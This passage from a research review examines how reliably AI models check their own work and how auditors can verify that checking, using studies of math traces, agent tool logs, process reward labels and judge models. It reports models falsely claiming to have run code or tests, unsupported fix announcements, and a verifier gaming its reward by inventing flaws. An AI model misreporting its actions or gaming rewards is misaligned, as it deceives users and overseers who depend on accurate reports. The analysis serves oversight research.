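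The published examples suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of it. A proof counts as mislabelled if the label on a single step differs. One of the 26 is a 19-step proof that stops before reaching its conclusion. All four models accepted every step, but the benchmark marks the last step incorrect because the argument is unfinished. Marking the last step wrong when the ending is missing is a convention, and the models were unlikely to follow it without being told.

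Another of the 26 concerns a large set of numbers with small prime factors. Step 5 argues by induction that the set contains many separate pairs whose product is a perfect square. Lean failed at this step, so the benchmark labels it unjustified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, which may be the better label. The induction in step 5 seems sound as an English argument about pairs. Step 6 instead counts the square roots of the products, and two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 are both 36. The Lean code for step 5 already counted roots, so Lean's verdict was correct for the code but did not apply to the English claim.

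Lean's counterpart to "I checked this" is the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found an explicit "sorry" in one training proof labelled correct, and none in the benchmark's correct proofs. Anyone who uses a proof assistant as ground truth should search for such placeholders first.

### Claims about code

Claims that models make when answering questions about software can be partly checked. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a model extract the claims in an agent's explanation as facts in Datalog, a logic programming language, and a program then tested whether the required conclusion followed from them. The method validated the agent's reasoning for 13 of 20 known bugs involving uninitialised variables. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, it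 caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgements.

A full verification would check that the code supports the agent's claims and that those claims support the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues test only the second and leave the first to future work. As in case C, a false account of the code can therefore pass if its claims support the conclusion.

### Comparing claimed actions with a log

The claim "I ran the tests and they all passed" describes an event that an agent's tool log should have recorded, even though it contains no equation. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Every such claim is false in that situation, so comparing it with the log is trivial. When an agent does have tools, the auditor has to find the matching log entry and check its timing and output.

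| What the log shows | What follows for "I ran the tests and they all passed" |
|---|---|
| No test command | Unperformed check, as far as the log goes |
| Tests ran and passed, but the agent edited the code afterwards | True of an earlier version, unsupported for this one |
| Tests ran and two failed | The agent misreported its own check |
| Tests ran on the final version and passed | The claim is true, though the tests may be too weak |

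In the last row, only a replay against the task's official tests can show whether the verdict was right. Similarly, a log can show that an agent opened a page before citing it, but someone has to read the page to check whether it supports the statement.

First-hand counts from 2026 are scarce. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* compared ten announced fixes with file dates, and also searched the code for the identifier each announcement named and for a call to it. Four of the ten failed the code search. In two of those four, the agent had given the wrong location for the fix, so the work may have existed elsewhere.

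The log can be wrong too. *Hearsay* (2026) compares the records kept by several agent harnesses (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and saves the results) with an independent copy of the traffic. One harness, SWE-agent, left 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent out of its saved record, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one gap. SWE-agent had discarded 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The other two had no explanation. Most of the missing calls never ran, so the log correctly shows no result for them, but it also omits the model's attempt. An auditor who sees only the saved record can't tell whether a model asked for a test and was refused or never asked.

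Matching claims to entries also needs a rule about repetition. If an agent says it ran the tests twice and the log has one run, a program that looks for any matching entry will accept both claims. Allowing each entry to support only one claim fixes this, but it fails on logs that store identical results only once. When *Hearsay* applied such a rule to 28 records from another harness, cline, which keeps that kind of log, it flagged 21 of them.

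## Comparing a check's verdict with the truth

An auditor who knows whether a result was right can score a check's verdict on it without reading the working, and so can count false passes and false alarms over thousands of traces. Researchers have done this for written mathematics by following a model's answer through its trace, and for agents by rebuilding the solution as it stood when the agent first checked it.

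### Following an answer through the trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected traces from eight open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model generated 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH500. More than half of the traces are for the 60 AIME problems, which each model attempted 32 times.

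A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and recorded candidate answers. A line counts as a candidate if it gives the quantity the problem asks for or is one trivial step away from it. A rule-based program, not the model, judged whether each candidate was right by comparing it with the known answer. Four people then examined 426 candidates from 100 traces and found that about 94% were correctly located and in the right form. They saw only the candidates the model had found, so how often the model misses candidates is unknown.

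Two successive candidates form a transition, and Kang and colleagues sort transitions into five types. The last two columns of this table describe them in the terms used for checks.

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Closest verdict | Pen problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct pass | 336, then 336 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | False pass | 326, then 326 |
| Wrong | Right | Detected error, repaired | 326, then 336 |
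| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Detected error, not repaired | 326, then 346 |
| Right | Wrong | False alarm that the model acted on | 336, then 326 |

Kang and colleagues call the first two types confirmatory and the third corrective. Over 90% of transitions were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Long and colleagues similarly found that 85–95% of rechecks were confirmatory. In both studies, the confirmatory label covers keeping a wrong answer as well as keeping a right one.

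### How many of the kept answers were wrong

*First Try Matters* charts the split of confirmatory transitions into those two kinds, but its text gives no figures for it. The paper tabulates how often the first and final answers were right and the average number of candidate answers per trace. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many kept answers were wrong and an upper bound on how many wrong answers survived.

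| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Kept answers that were wrong (estimate) | Wrong first answers still wrong at the end (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 11% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 18% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 44% | 92% |

The figures in the fourth column are based on two assumptions. The first is that, within each problem set, traces with wrong answers contain as many candidates as traces with right ones, and the second is that models keep wrong answers as often as right ones. Either assumption could be wrong. Models probably change wrong answers more often than right ones, in which case the true figures are lower.

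The last column needs fewer assumptions. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 10.9% of its first answers and 9.4% of its final answers wrong, so at most 86% of its wrong first answers stayed wrong. The true share may be lower because some of the wrong final answers may have been right at first. The column also includes any traces that never returned to their first answer.

The models rank very differently in the two columns. The weakest model's kept answers were wrong about four times as often as the strongest model's, but the two models kept similar shares of their wrong first answers, 92% and 86%. The gap in the fourth column therefore comes mostly from how often the models' first answers were right, and hardly at all from how well they reconsider.

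Single transitions were also measured directly in two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on reasoning traces. After a wrong answer, the next candidate was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. These models therefore kept at most 94–96% of the wrong answers they reconsidered, and the exact share is lower because they replaced some with a different wrong answer. The distilled 7B model in the table kept at least three quarters of the wrong answers it reconsidered, if 44% of its transitions began from a wrong answer and fewer than 10% of all transitions changed the answer.

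Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models to teach them correction, using five training sets built from the same 6,000 problems. The share of traces containing a successful correction ranged from none in one set to all in another, but the rate at which the models fixed wrong answers showed no trend. Training on longer, more reflective traces did improve the first answer. Models trained on traces that continued to the sixth candidate answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first, and nearly all of that gain was already present in the first candidate.

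Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.6 points between the first and final answers on Olympiad Bench. On AIME and AMC, no model gained more than 2.9 points, and three model-and-benchmark pairs lost accuracy. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas Olympiad answers are often expressions or sets of values, which a trace may first state incompletely or in a form the grading program rejects. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore be changes of notation.

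### Why a transition is only a proxy for a check

The extractor's instructions are to record every explicit presentation of an answer, including restatements. In case B of the pen problem, the model writes 326 in step 2, gets 326 again in its check and repeats 326 in the last line. That makes three candidates and two confirmatory transitions, but only one check. In the version where the model catches its mistake, the candidates are 326, 336 and 336. The check worked, but one of the two transitions is still confirmatory because the model restated its corrected answer at the end.

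Restatement probably accounts for much of the 90%. Magistral-Small, one of the eight models, averaged 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH500 and 3.9 on the much harder AIME 2024. It seems unlikely to have run eight separate checks on an easy problem. More repetition on easier problems also biases the count towards answers that were right from the start.

The extractor also finishes trivial calculations itself. If a problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and the trace reaches N = 2016, the extractor records the answer 16. When the model writes 16 a line later, the pair of answers counts as a reflection, although the model has only finished its solution.

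Other checks produce no transition. For example, rechecking 17 − 3 = 14 tests an intermediate result, so it produces no candidate answer. About three quarters of the checks counted in *ReasoningFlow* are of this kind.

The method also infers the check's verdict from what the model did next. Suppose the model in case E trusts its quotient of 15, declares 336 wrong, fails to find a better answer and returns to 336. The check was a false alarm, but the transition looks like a correct pass. A model may also change its answer because it tried another approach, without having tested the first answer. The rates above describe how stable answers are, and they are evidence about false checks only to the extent that the model tested its answer between one answer and the next.

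### Checks after the answer

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower stretch of text from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, the extra round of verification that a model often adds after reaching an initial answer.

DeepSeek-R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones in this phase, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and replaced three right ones with wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 ended with a wrong answer on 158 of the 1,931 MATH and AIME problems in the study's main data. If the analysis of checks used the same traces, DeepSeek-R1 fixed the formatting of about 3% of its wrong answers and found no real mistakes.

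That result is worse than the one in *First Try Matters*, where up to a fifth of wrong first answers became right by the end of the trace. That paper measures from the first candidate answer anywhere in the trace, which can be a tentative guess that the model would have revisited anyway. The measurement here starts from an answer followed by a distinct round of verification, which the model had presumably settled on. If so, models correct some early guesses but have much more trouble correcting an answer they have already accepted.

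Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the kind of reflection, since most post-answer checks repeat the same reasoning and add little that could expose a mistake. They contrast this with a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 found that its coordinates gave a whole triangle an area of 81, when the problem gave one part of it an area of 288. It traced the contradiction to the coordinates, which came from code that only drew the figure, and started over without them. Traces in which the model identified the cause of a contradiction were rare.

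To test the explanation, the researchers took 62 traces in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to say what had caused the failure, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The prompt included worked examples. The models then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62.

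This is a large effect, but it's hard to say what produced it. Chen and colleagues note that the experiment does not isolate how much each kind of reflection contributed. They report no comparison with a plain second attempt from the same point, which would also have solved some of the problems by chance. The prompt may also reveal that the answer was wrong, since asking a model why its attempt failed implies that it did. All 62 answers were wrong, so no false alarm was possible. A prompt that leads a model to abandon 43 wrong answers might also lead it to abandon many right ones, and an auditor would want to know both numbers.

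The finding may not hold for newer models. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on MiniMax-M2, which answered 94% of problems correctly, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax-M2's traces with more self-monitoring were more likely to end in a correct answer. There was no such association in the earlier models.

### Replaying an agent's first solution

An auditor can compare a check's verdict with the truth more reliably when an agent ran the check, because someone else can test the same files or running service. Luo and colleagues make use of this in their study of terminal agents, which covers ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and six from the Qwen family. Each model attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times, which gave 2,669 usable runs.

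For every run, the procedure was as follows:

1. Three judge models read the log and located the exact command after which a complete solution first existed. They found one in 96% of runs.
2. The judges decided whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether the output of its first round of checks exposed an error, supported a pass or gave no usable result.
3. A program set up a fresh copy of the task's environment and replayed the agent's commands up to the point the judges had marked.
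4. The task's official tests graded the solution in that state.

The replay matters because agents keep working after they check. In the earlier Coq example, if the official tests had been run only at the end, the proof would have passed, and the compiler's rejection of the first version would have looked like a false alarm. Of the 2,549 replays Luo and colleagues attempted, 98% produced a valid grade.

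Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although the base prompt had no instruction to do so. Correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time, and when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. These figures are averages over the ten models, which differ considerably.

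| Agent's model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | Error signals that were right | Passes that were right | Exposed errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 98.7% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 92.9% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 89.3% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 86.9% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
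| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passing verdicts were less than half as likely to be right as GPT-5.5's. Stronger models presumably make fewer obvious mistakes, and the rest are harder to catch. The smaller model's mistakes more often crash a program.

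### What the judges counted as a verdict

The official tests determine whether a solution was right. The verdict is a judge model's reading of the log, and its definition differs from the word's usual meaning in two ways.

The judges classified the output of the agent's commands, regardless of how the agent interpreted it. If a printed file plainly violated the task and the agent continued anyway, the check still counted as exposing an error. Some of the 61.43% may therefore be errors that appeared in the output but that the agent missed, which is as bad for a user as if the check had passed.

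A narrow check could also count as a pass for the whole solution. If an agent only confirmed that the required file existed, and it did, the judges were to record a pass. A stricter definition would judge each check only on the property it tested. Many of these passes would then be correct, and the agent's mistake would be testing too little. So the 38.57% of wrong solutions that escaped detection is best read as the share that passed the tests the agent chose to run, some of which were probably weak.

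The verdict also covers only the first round of checks, up to the first repair, and agents often caught mistakes later. Multiplying the table's columns for each model (the share of solutions that were wrong, the share of those exposed, and the share of those repaired) gives an average improvement of about 18.5 points across all ten models. The improvement between first and final solutions was 25.4 points. Most of the remaining 7 points must come from wrong solutions that passed the first round but that the agent fixed anyway.

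At least two of the three judges agreed exactly in 96% of runs, and one judge's labels were used for the rest. All three agreed on the verdict and related labels in 85% of runs, and on the location of the first solution in 74%. Luo and colleagues compared the judges with human-corrected labels on 20 runs and found accuracy between 77% and 87%. Those figures cover whether a solution existed, whether a check followed and what it found, but not the location, on which the judges agreed least. Errors in location matter because a replay that stops one command too early or too late may grade a different solution from the one the agent checked.

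### How much a pass is worth

As with the strong and weak solvers earlier, much of the low reliability of a pass comes from how often the first solutions were wrong, and not from the checking. Bayes' rule separates the two. Let *a* be the share of solutions that are right before the check, *r* the share of right solutions that pass, and *w* the share of wrong solutions that pass. Out of all solutions, a fraction *a* × *r* are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − *a*) × *w* are wrong and pass. The chance that a solution is right, given that it passed, is the first of these divided by their sum:

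P(right, given a pass) = *a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*)

For the average agent, *r* is 0.9025 and *w* is 1 − 0.6143 = 0.3857. (This *w* is very slightly too high, because it includes the few checks that ended without a usable result.)

If 300 of 1,000 solutions are right, about 271 of the right ones and about 270 of the 700 wrong ones pass, so a pass verdict is correct 50% of the time. If 800 are right, about 722 right and 77 wrong solutions pass, so a pass verdict is correct 90% of the time.

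The same reasoning applies to error signals. The share of right solutions that draw one is at most 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975.

| Solutions right before the check | Passes that are right | Error signals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that error signals are usually reliable and that passes are weak evidence. This holds for the agents and tasks they studied, where about a third of first solutions were correct. At 80% initial accuracy, passes would be more reliable than error signals. At 95%, three in four error signals would be false alarms, so an agent that acted on them would mostly be repairing correct solutions.

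A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by *r* / *w*, here about 2.3, whatever the odds were before, so this factor measures the check alone. A check that passed everything would have a factor of 1, and a pass from it would carry no information.

The table simplifies by holding *r* and *w* fixed. Among the ten agents, *w* tended to rise with initial accuracy, from 30% for Qwen3.5-9B to about 50% for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5's rates, a pass at 80% initial accuracy would be right 88% of the time instead of 90%, a small correction. The lower rows are extrapolations because no agent in the study got more than half of its first solutions right.

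A single published reliability figure also hides differences between easy and hard tasks. An agent with 30% initial accuracy may be right on 50% of the easier half of its tasks and 10% of the harder half. By the table, its passes would be right 70% of the time on the easier half and 21% on the harder half. In this case, passes are least reliable on the tasks where a user most needs them.

Studies of written traces run into the same difficulty: the many useless reflections in DeltaBench come from a sample with a low *a*.

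### Training agents to check

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the checks. They had a smaller model produce a complete solution and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, test and repair it. They then trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part of the work. This raised accuracy on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points for three Qwen3.5 models. Training on the stronger model's entire runs raised accuracy less, by 1.1 to 8.6 points, perhaps because in those runs the stronger model checks only its own work, which doesn't contain mistakes like the smaller model's. After the new training, the smaller models corrected more wrong solutions, but the published breakdown does not separate better detection from better repair. Their first solutions also improved, by 5.5 points on average, although the training did not target them.

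### Scoring a model's assessment of its own proof

When there is no official test, as with a proof in ordinary English, a trained verifier has to stand in for the truth. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, so they made the self-assessment part of the reward.

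The model writes a proof and then an analysis of that proof, ending in a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier scores the proof on the same scale. If the output has the right format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score, *s′* is the score the model gave itself, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the analysis. The table works out the reward for several cases, assuming a flawless analysis (*m* = 1).

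| Verifier's score | Model's own score | In the terms used for checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | False pass | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Detected error | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False pass on a proof with minor gaps | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Detected error | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | False alarm | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | Correct pass | 1.00 |

A false pass on a hopeless proof gets no reward. Admitting the flaw gets 0.24, and fixing it before submitting gets much more. False passes and false alarms both reduce the reward by 0.24, so a bias towards either doesn't increase it.

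The factor *m* addresses case E, a right verdict reached by bad working. Shao and colleagues noticed during training that the verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. So they trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. With this feedback, the second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so an audit of verdicts alone would have missed the improvement.

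After training, the model's scores for its own proofs were informative. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it produced 32 proofs per problem, revising each until it gave the proof full marks or ran out of attempts. The proofs it rated highest also received higher scores from the verifier than its average proof. But the verifier had supplied the reward for those self-assessments, so the training was partly meant to make the two agree, and both may miss the same flaws.

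Human graders offer a more independent but small test. For the hardest problems, the model kept refining its proofs until one passed all 64 of its verification attempts or it reached a limit. Repeated attempts by one model are not independent, and a flaw the model cannot detect will get past all 64. If the attempts were independent, and each as informative as a terminal agent's pass, five passes would raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 97%. Experts still gave full marks to the model's proofs for 20 of the 24 contest problems. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of fully solved problems had passed every attempt, and on the others the model typically identified the real faults in its own work.

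## How reliable models are as annotators of steps

Few groups can pay people to label a million steps, so most large audits use language models, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did for its proof scores. The published rates therefore include the models' labeling errors.

### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling, the most common cheap method, does not use a judge. A model continues the trace several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known correct answer. The step's soft score is the fraction that do. Its hard label is "right" if at least one continuation succeeds and "wrong" if none does.

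Both numbers estimate the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues note that researchers call models of either quantity "process reward models". Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness is a property of the trace and should not depend on which model continues it. This table uses invented counts to show how the chance of success can disagree with the step's correctness.

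| Step | In truth | Successes out of 8 | Soft score | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 24 = 336 | Right | 8 | 1.00 | Right |
| 14 × 24 = 326, which the model later corrects in six continuations | Wrong | 6 | 0.75 | Right |
| A sound first step in an Olympiad problem that the model can't finish | Right | 0 | 0.00 | Wrong |
| 336 / 24 = 15, as a check on 336 (case E) | Wrong | 8 | 1.00 | Right |

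A model that is better at catching its own mistakes will label more wrong steps as right. The last row is the biggest problem for an audit of checks. The trace already contains the right answer, and a bad check seldom changes it, so nearly every continuation succeeds. A bare "I checked this" after 336 would also score 1.00.

Sampling more continuations makes hard labels more reliable for right steps but not for wrong ones, because a single successful continuation is enough to label a step "right". If the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the probability that the wrong step is labelled "right" is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, with eight continuations and 99.9% with 64. A right step from which the model succeeds 20% of the time is labelled "wrong" in 17% of cases with eight continuations and almost never with 64. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*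 (2026), steps labelled "right" with very few successes behave in training like mislabelled steps, because those successes tend to be incidental.

Soft scores keep that information, but they are noisy when there are few continuations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the sampling could give a different count. For example, if the true chance of success is 50%, eight continuations give a score of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 29% of the time.

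### Discounting successes that needed a correction

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. With seven Qwen models as generators, the hard labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps. Using a larger model didn't necessarily give better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%.

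In the first part of the remedy, a judge model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the second row of the table above, all six successes would become failures, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0. This change raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the generator and the judge. Because the judge looks for explicit corrections, it would probably miss a continuation that uses 336 without comment where the trace had said 326.

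The second part deals mainly with correct steps that received low scores. Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the filtered labels and have it score the same steps again. They replace a label with the model's score when the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain the model and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They argue that few wrong labels remain after filtering, so a large difference is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. This argument is generous to the filtered labels, which still differ from human judgments on about three steps in ten.

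The method still raised the reward model's average F1 on ProcessBench, from 30.4 when trained on the raw labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with both parts. (The accuracies printed beside the 44.3 imply an F1 of about 47.) But the final model found the first wrong step in only 47% of erroneous solutions, averaged over the four problem sets.

In one worked example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8.

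The other example is meant to show a correct step that the raw-label model scored too low, at 40.3, and the final model scored 89.1. The solution converts 212 from base 3 and correctly gets 23. But the printed line begins 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1, which is 22, before continuing with 18 + 3 + 2 = 23. This may be only a misprint. If the error was in the original solution, the step has a correct result but faulty working, like case E, and the final model scored it higher than the raw-label model did.

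### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A judge model that reads the step itself should do better on such cases. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this by giving models solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning. They started from problems in GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and damaged either the solution or the question in one of four ways:

- **Missing premises** (258 items): the question lacks a fact that the solution uses.
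- **Shuffled reasoning** (259): the steps are in random order.
- **Missing reasoning** (228): the solution skips an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning** (256): the solution asserts the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, graded these 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 meant flawless, so any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw. The instructions included graded examples, one of which lost two points for steps in the wrong order. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one with both wrong reasoning and wrong answers. In addition, 195 people in the United States each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

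| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4–99.9% |
| Reject invalid reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2–83.4% |

o1 had the lowest score in the last row. GPT-5 rejected 51.6% of the invalid solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Sun and colleagues call the distance between the first row and the last the production-evaluation gap. It is 6 points for people and much larger for most of the models.

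The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor. People graded only grade-school problems from GSM8K, while the models also graded competition problems, on which the models did worse. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their success may come from grading more harshly in general.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of flaw. Models were good at detecting circular reasoning, many did badly on shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps, where people were close to chance. In one solution with a missing step, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution computes 60 − 20 = 40 and then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles, leaving out 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission, assumed that the student had done the subtraction without writing it down, and gave full marks. Many teachers would do the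 same, so the models' poor results on missing steps may partly reflect a strict rubric. GPT-6 Astra made a less excusable error when it gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' reasoning. The graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. When they accepted a flawed solution, they either missed the flaw ("blind endorsement") or noticed something odd and made up a reason to accept it ("forced rationalization").

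Reward models had similar trouble. Three process reward models and one that grades whole solutions rejected between 42% and 68% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Sun and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Monte Carlo labels are partly the cause, because a strong model can fill in a missing step and still reach the right answer, so the reward model learns that the gap was acceptable.

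### Does the right answer cause the acceptance?

Models might accept these solutions just because the flaws are subtle, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the final answer matters. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. They ran the altered text through the model and saved its activations (the internal values it computes) at the position of the answer. Then they ran the original text, replacing the activations at that position with the saved ones. The model was given the original text but processed the answer as if it were wrong.

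| Model | Verdicts that changed when the written answer changed | Verdicts that changed when only the activations changed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% |

When the correct answers in solutions with flawed reasoning were changed to wrong ones, every model rejected more than half of the solutions it had first accepted, so the correct answer was a cause of many acceptances. A wrong answer justifies rejection even if the reasoning is perfect, so these rejections don't show that the models noticed the flaws. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b rejected an empty argument only because a coefficient in the answer was 22 instead of 21. The experiment therefore suggests that the models were grading the answer, and it is weaker evidence of how well they can grade reasoning. It is also worrying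 that gpt-oss-20b still accepted 30% of the solutions it had first accepted, although both the reasoning and the answer were now wrong.

### What this means for case E

Case E has the right answer, 336, but its check gets 336 / 24 wrong. A judge that confirms 336 and skims the rest will pass it. The same judge will probably catch case B, where the answer is wrong. None of the study's four kinds of damage is an arithmetic slip, so it does not measure how often models would miss the one in case E. The bare claim in case A, if it followed a right answer, would be closer to the missing steps that every model handled poorly.

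This bias can distort a comparison as well as lower a rate. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 checks from failed traces and 1,000 from successful ones, and 100 in each sample are faulty. If the judge catches 95% of the faulty checks in the failed traces and 60% in the successful ones, it will flag 95 and 60. Faulty checks would then seem over one and a half times as common in failed traces, even though the true rates are equal.

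An auditor can test the judge on checks that a calculator can't settle by planting known errors in traces with correct answers and counting how many the judge finds.

### Finding the first error and labelling every step

Planted errors also let researchers test a judge without human labels. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) built chains of logical deductions and verified them with a symbolic prover. They then corrupted one step in each chain and recomputed the later steps from the corrupted result. For most kinds of error, the prover also confirmed that the corrupted step did not follow from the steps before it. They translated the chains into ordinary English and gave 100 of them, each 7 to 10 steps long, to five models.

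| Model | First wrong step found | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 63.2% |

The gap between the columns does not alone establish Chi and Wang's conclusion that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. To find the first error at step 4, a model has to classify four steps correctly in a row. If its mistakes were independent, Gemini 3.1, with 94.1% accuracy on each step, would succeed 0.941⁴, or 78%, of the time. It did slightly better. The same calculation gives 56% for GPT-5, which scored 57.5%. Kimi K2.5 is the exception, scoring below its predicted 16%.

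These chains are short and artificial. As with VeryTrace, errors on single steps add up over longer traces. A judge that labels 94.1% of steps correctly would label a 100-step trace without a mistake about once in 400 attempts.

### Agreement between two labelling models

When nobody knows the right labels, researchers often compare two annotators. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) did this for a system that answers questions by searching documents. QwQ-32B had labelled each step good or bad, and Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample of 500 steps under the same rubric, of which 499 had valid labels.

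| Kind of step | Steps in the sample | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 80.6% | 0.61 |

Cohen's κ is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their own proportion of "good" labels but assigned them at random. In the whole sample of 499 steps, QwQ-32B labeled 274 good and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 255 good. By chance, both would label a step "good" 274/499 × 255/499, or 28%, of the time and "bad" 22% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 80.6%, which gives a κ of (0.806 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.61.

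The two models agreed on 28 of the 50 reasoning steps, and the published figures imply that they would have agreed on about 25 by chance. With so few steps, the uncertainty range for κ is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

Kim and colleagues say the figure is low because deciding whether a passage of thinking adds new, useful information is subjective. They give it little weight because reasoning steps were only a tenth of their sample, but in an audit of reasoning traces, nearly every step is a reasoning step. However, their rubric marks a step as bad if it repeats earlier reasoning or adds nothing new, so a sound check might count as bad. Two models could disagree about whether a check added anything new and still agree on whether it was correct.

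QwQ-32B's labelling prompt included the right answer. If Claude Opus 4.7 also saw it, the high κ for answer steps may come largely from both models comparing the same two phrases.

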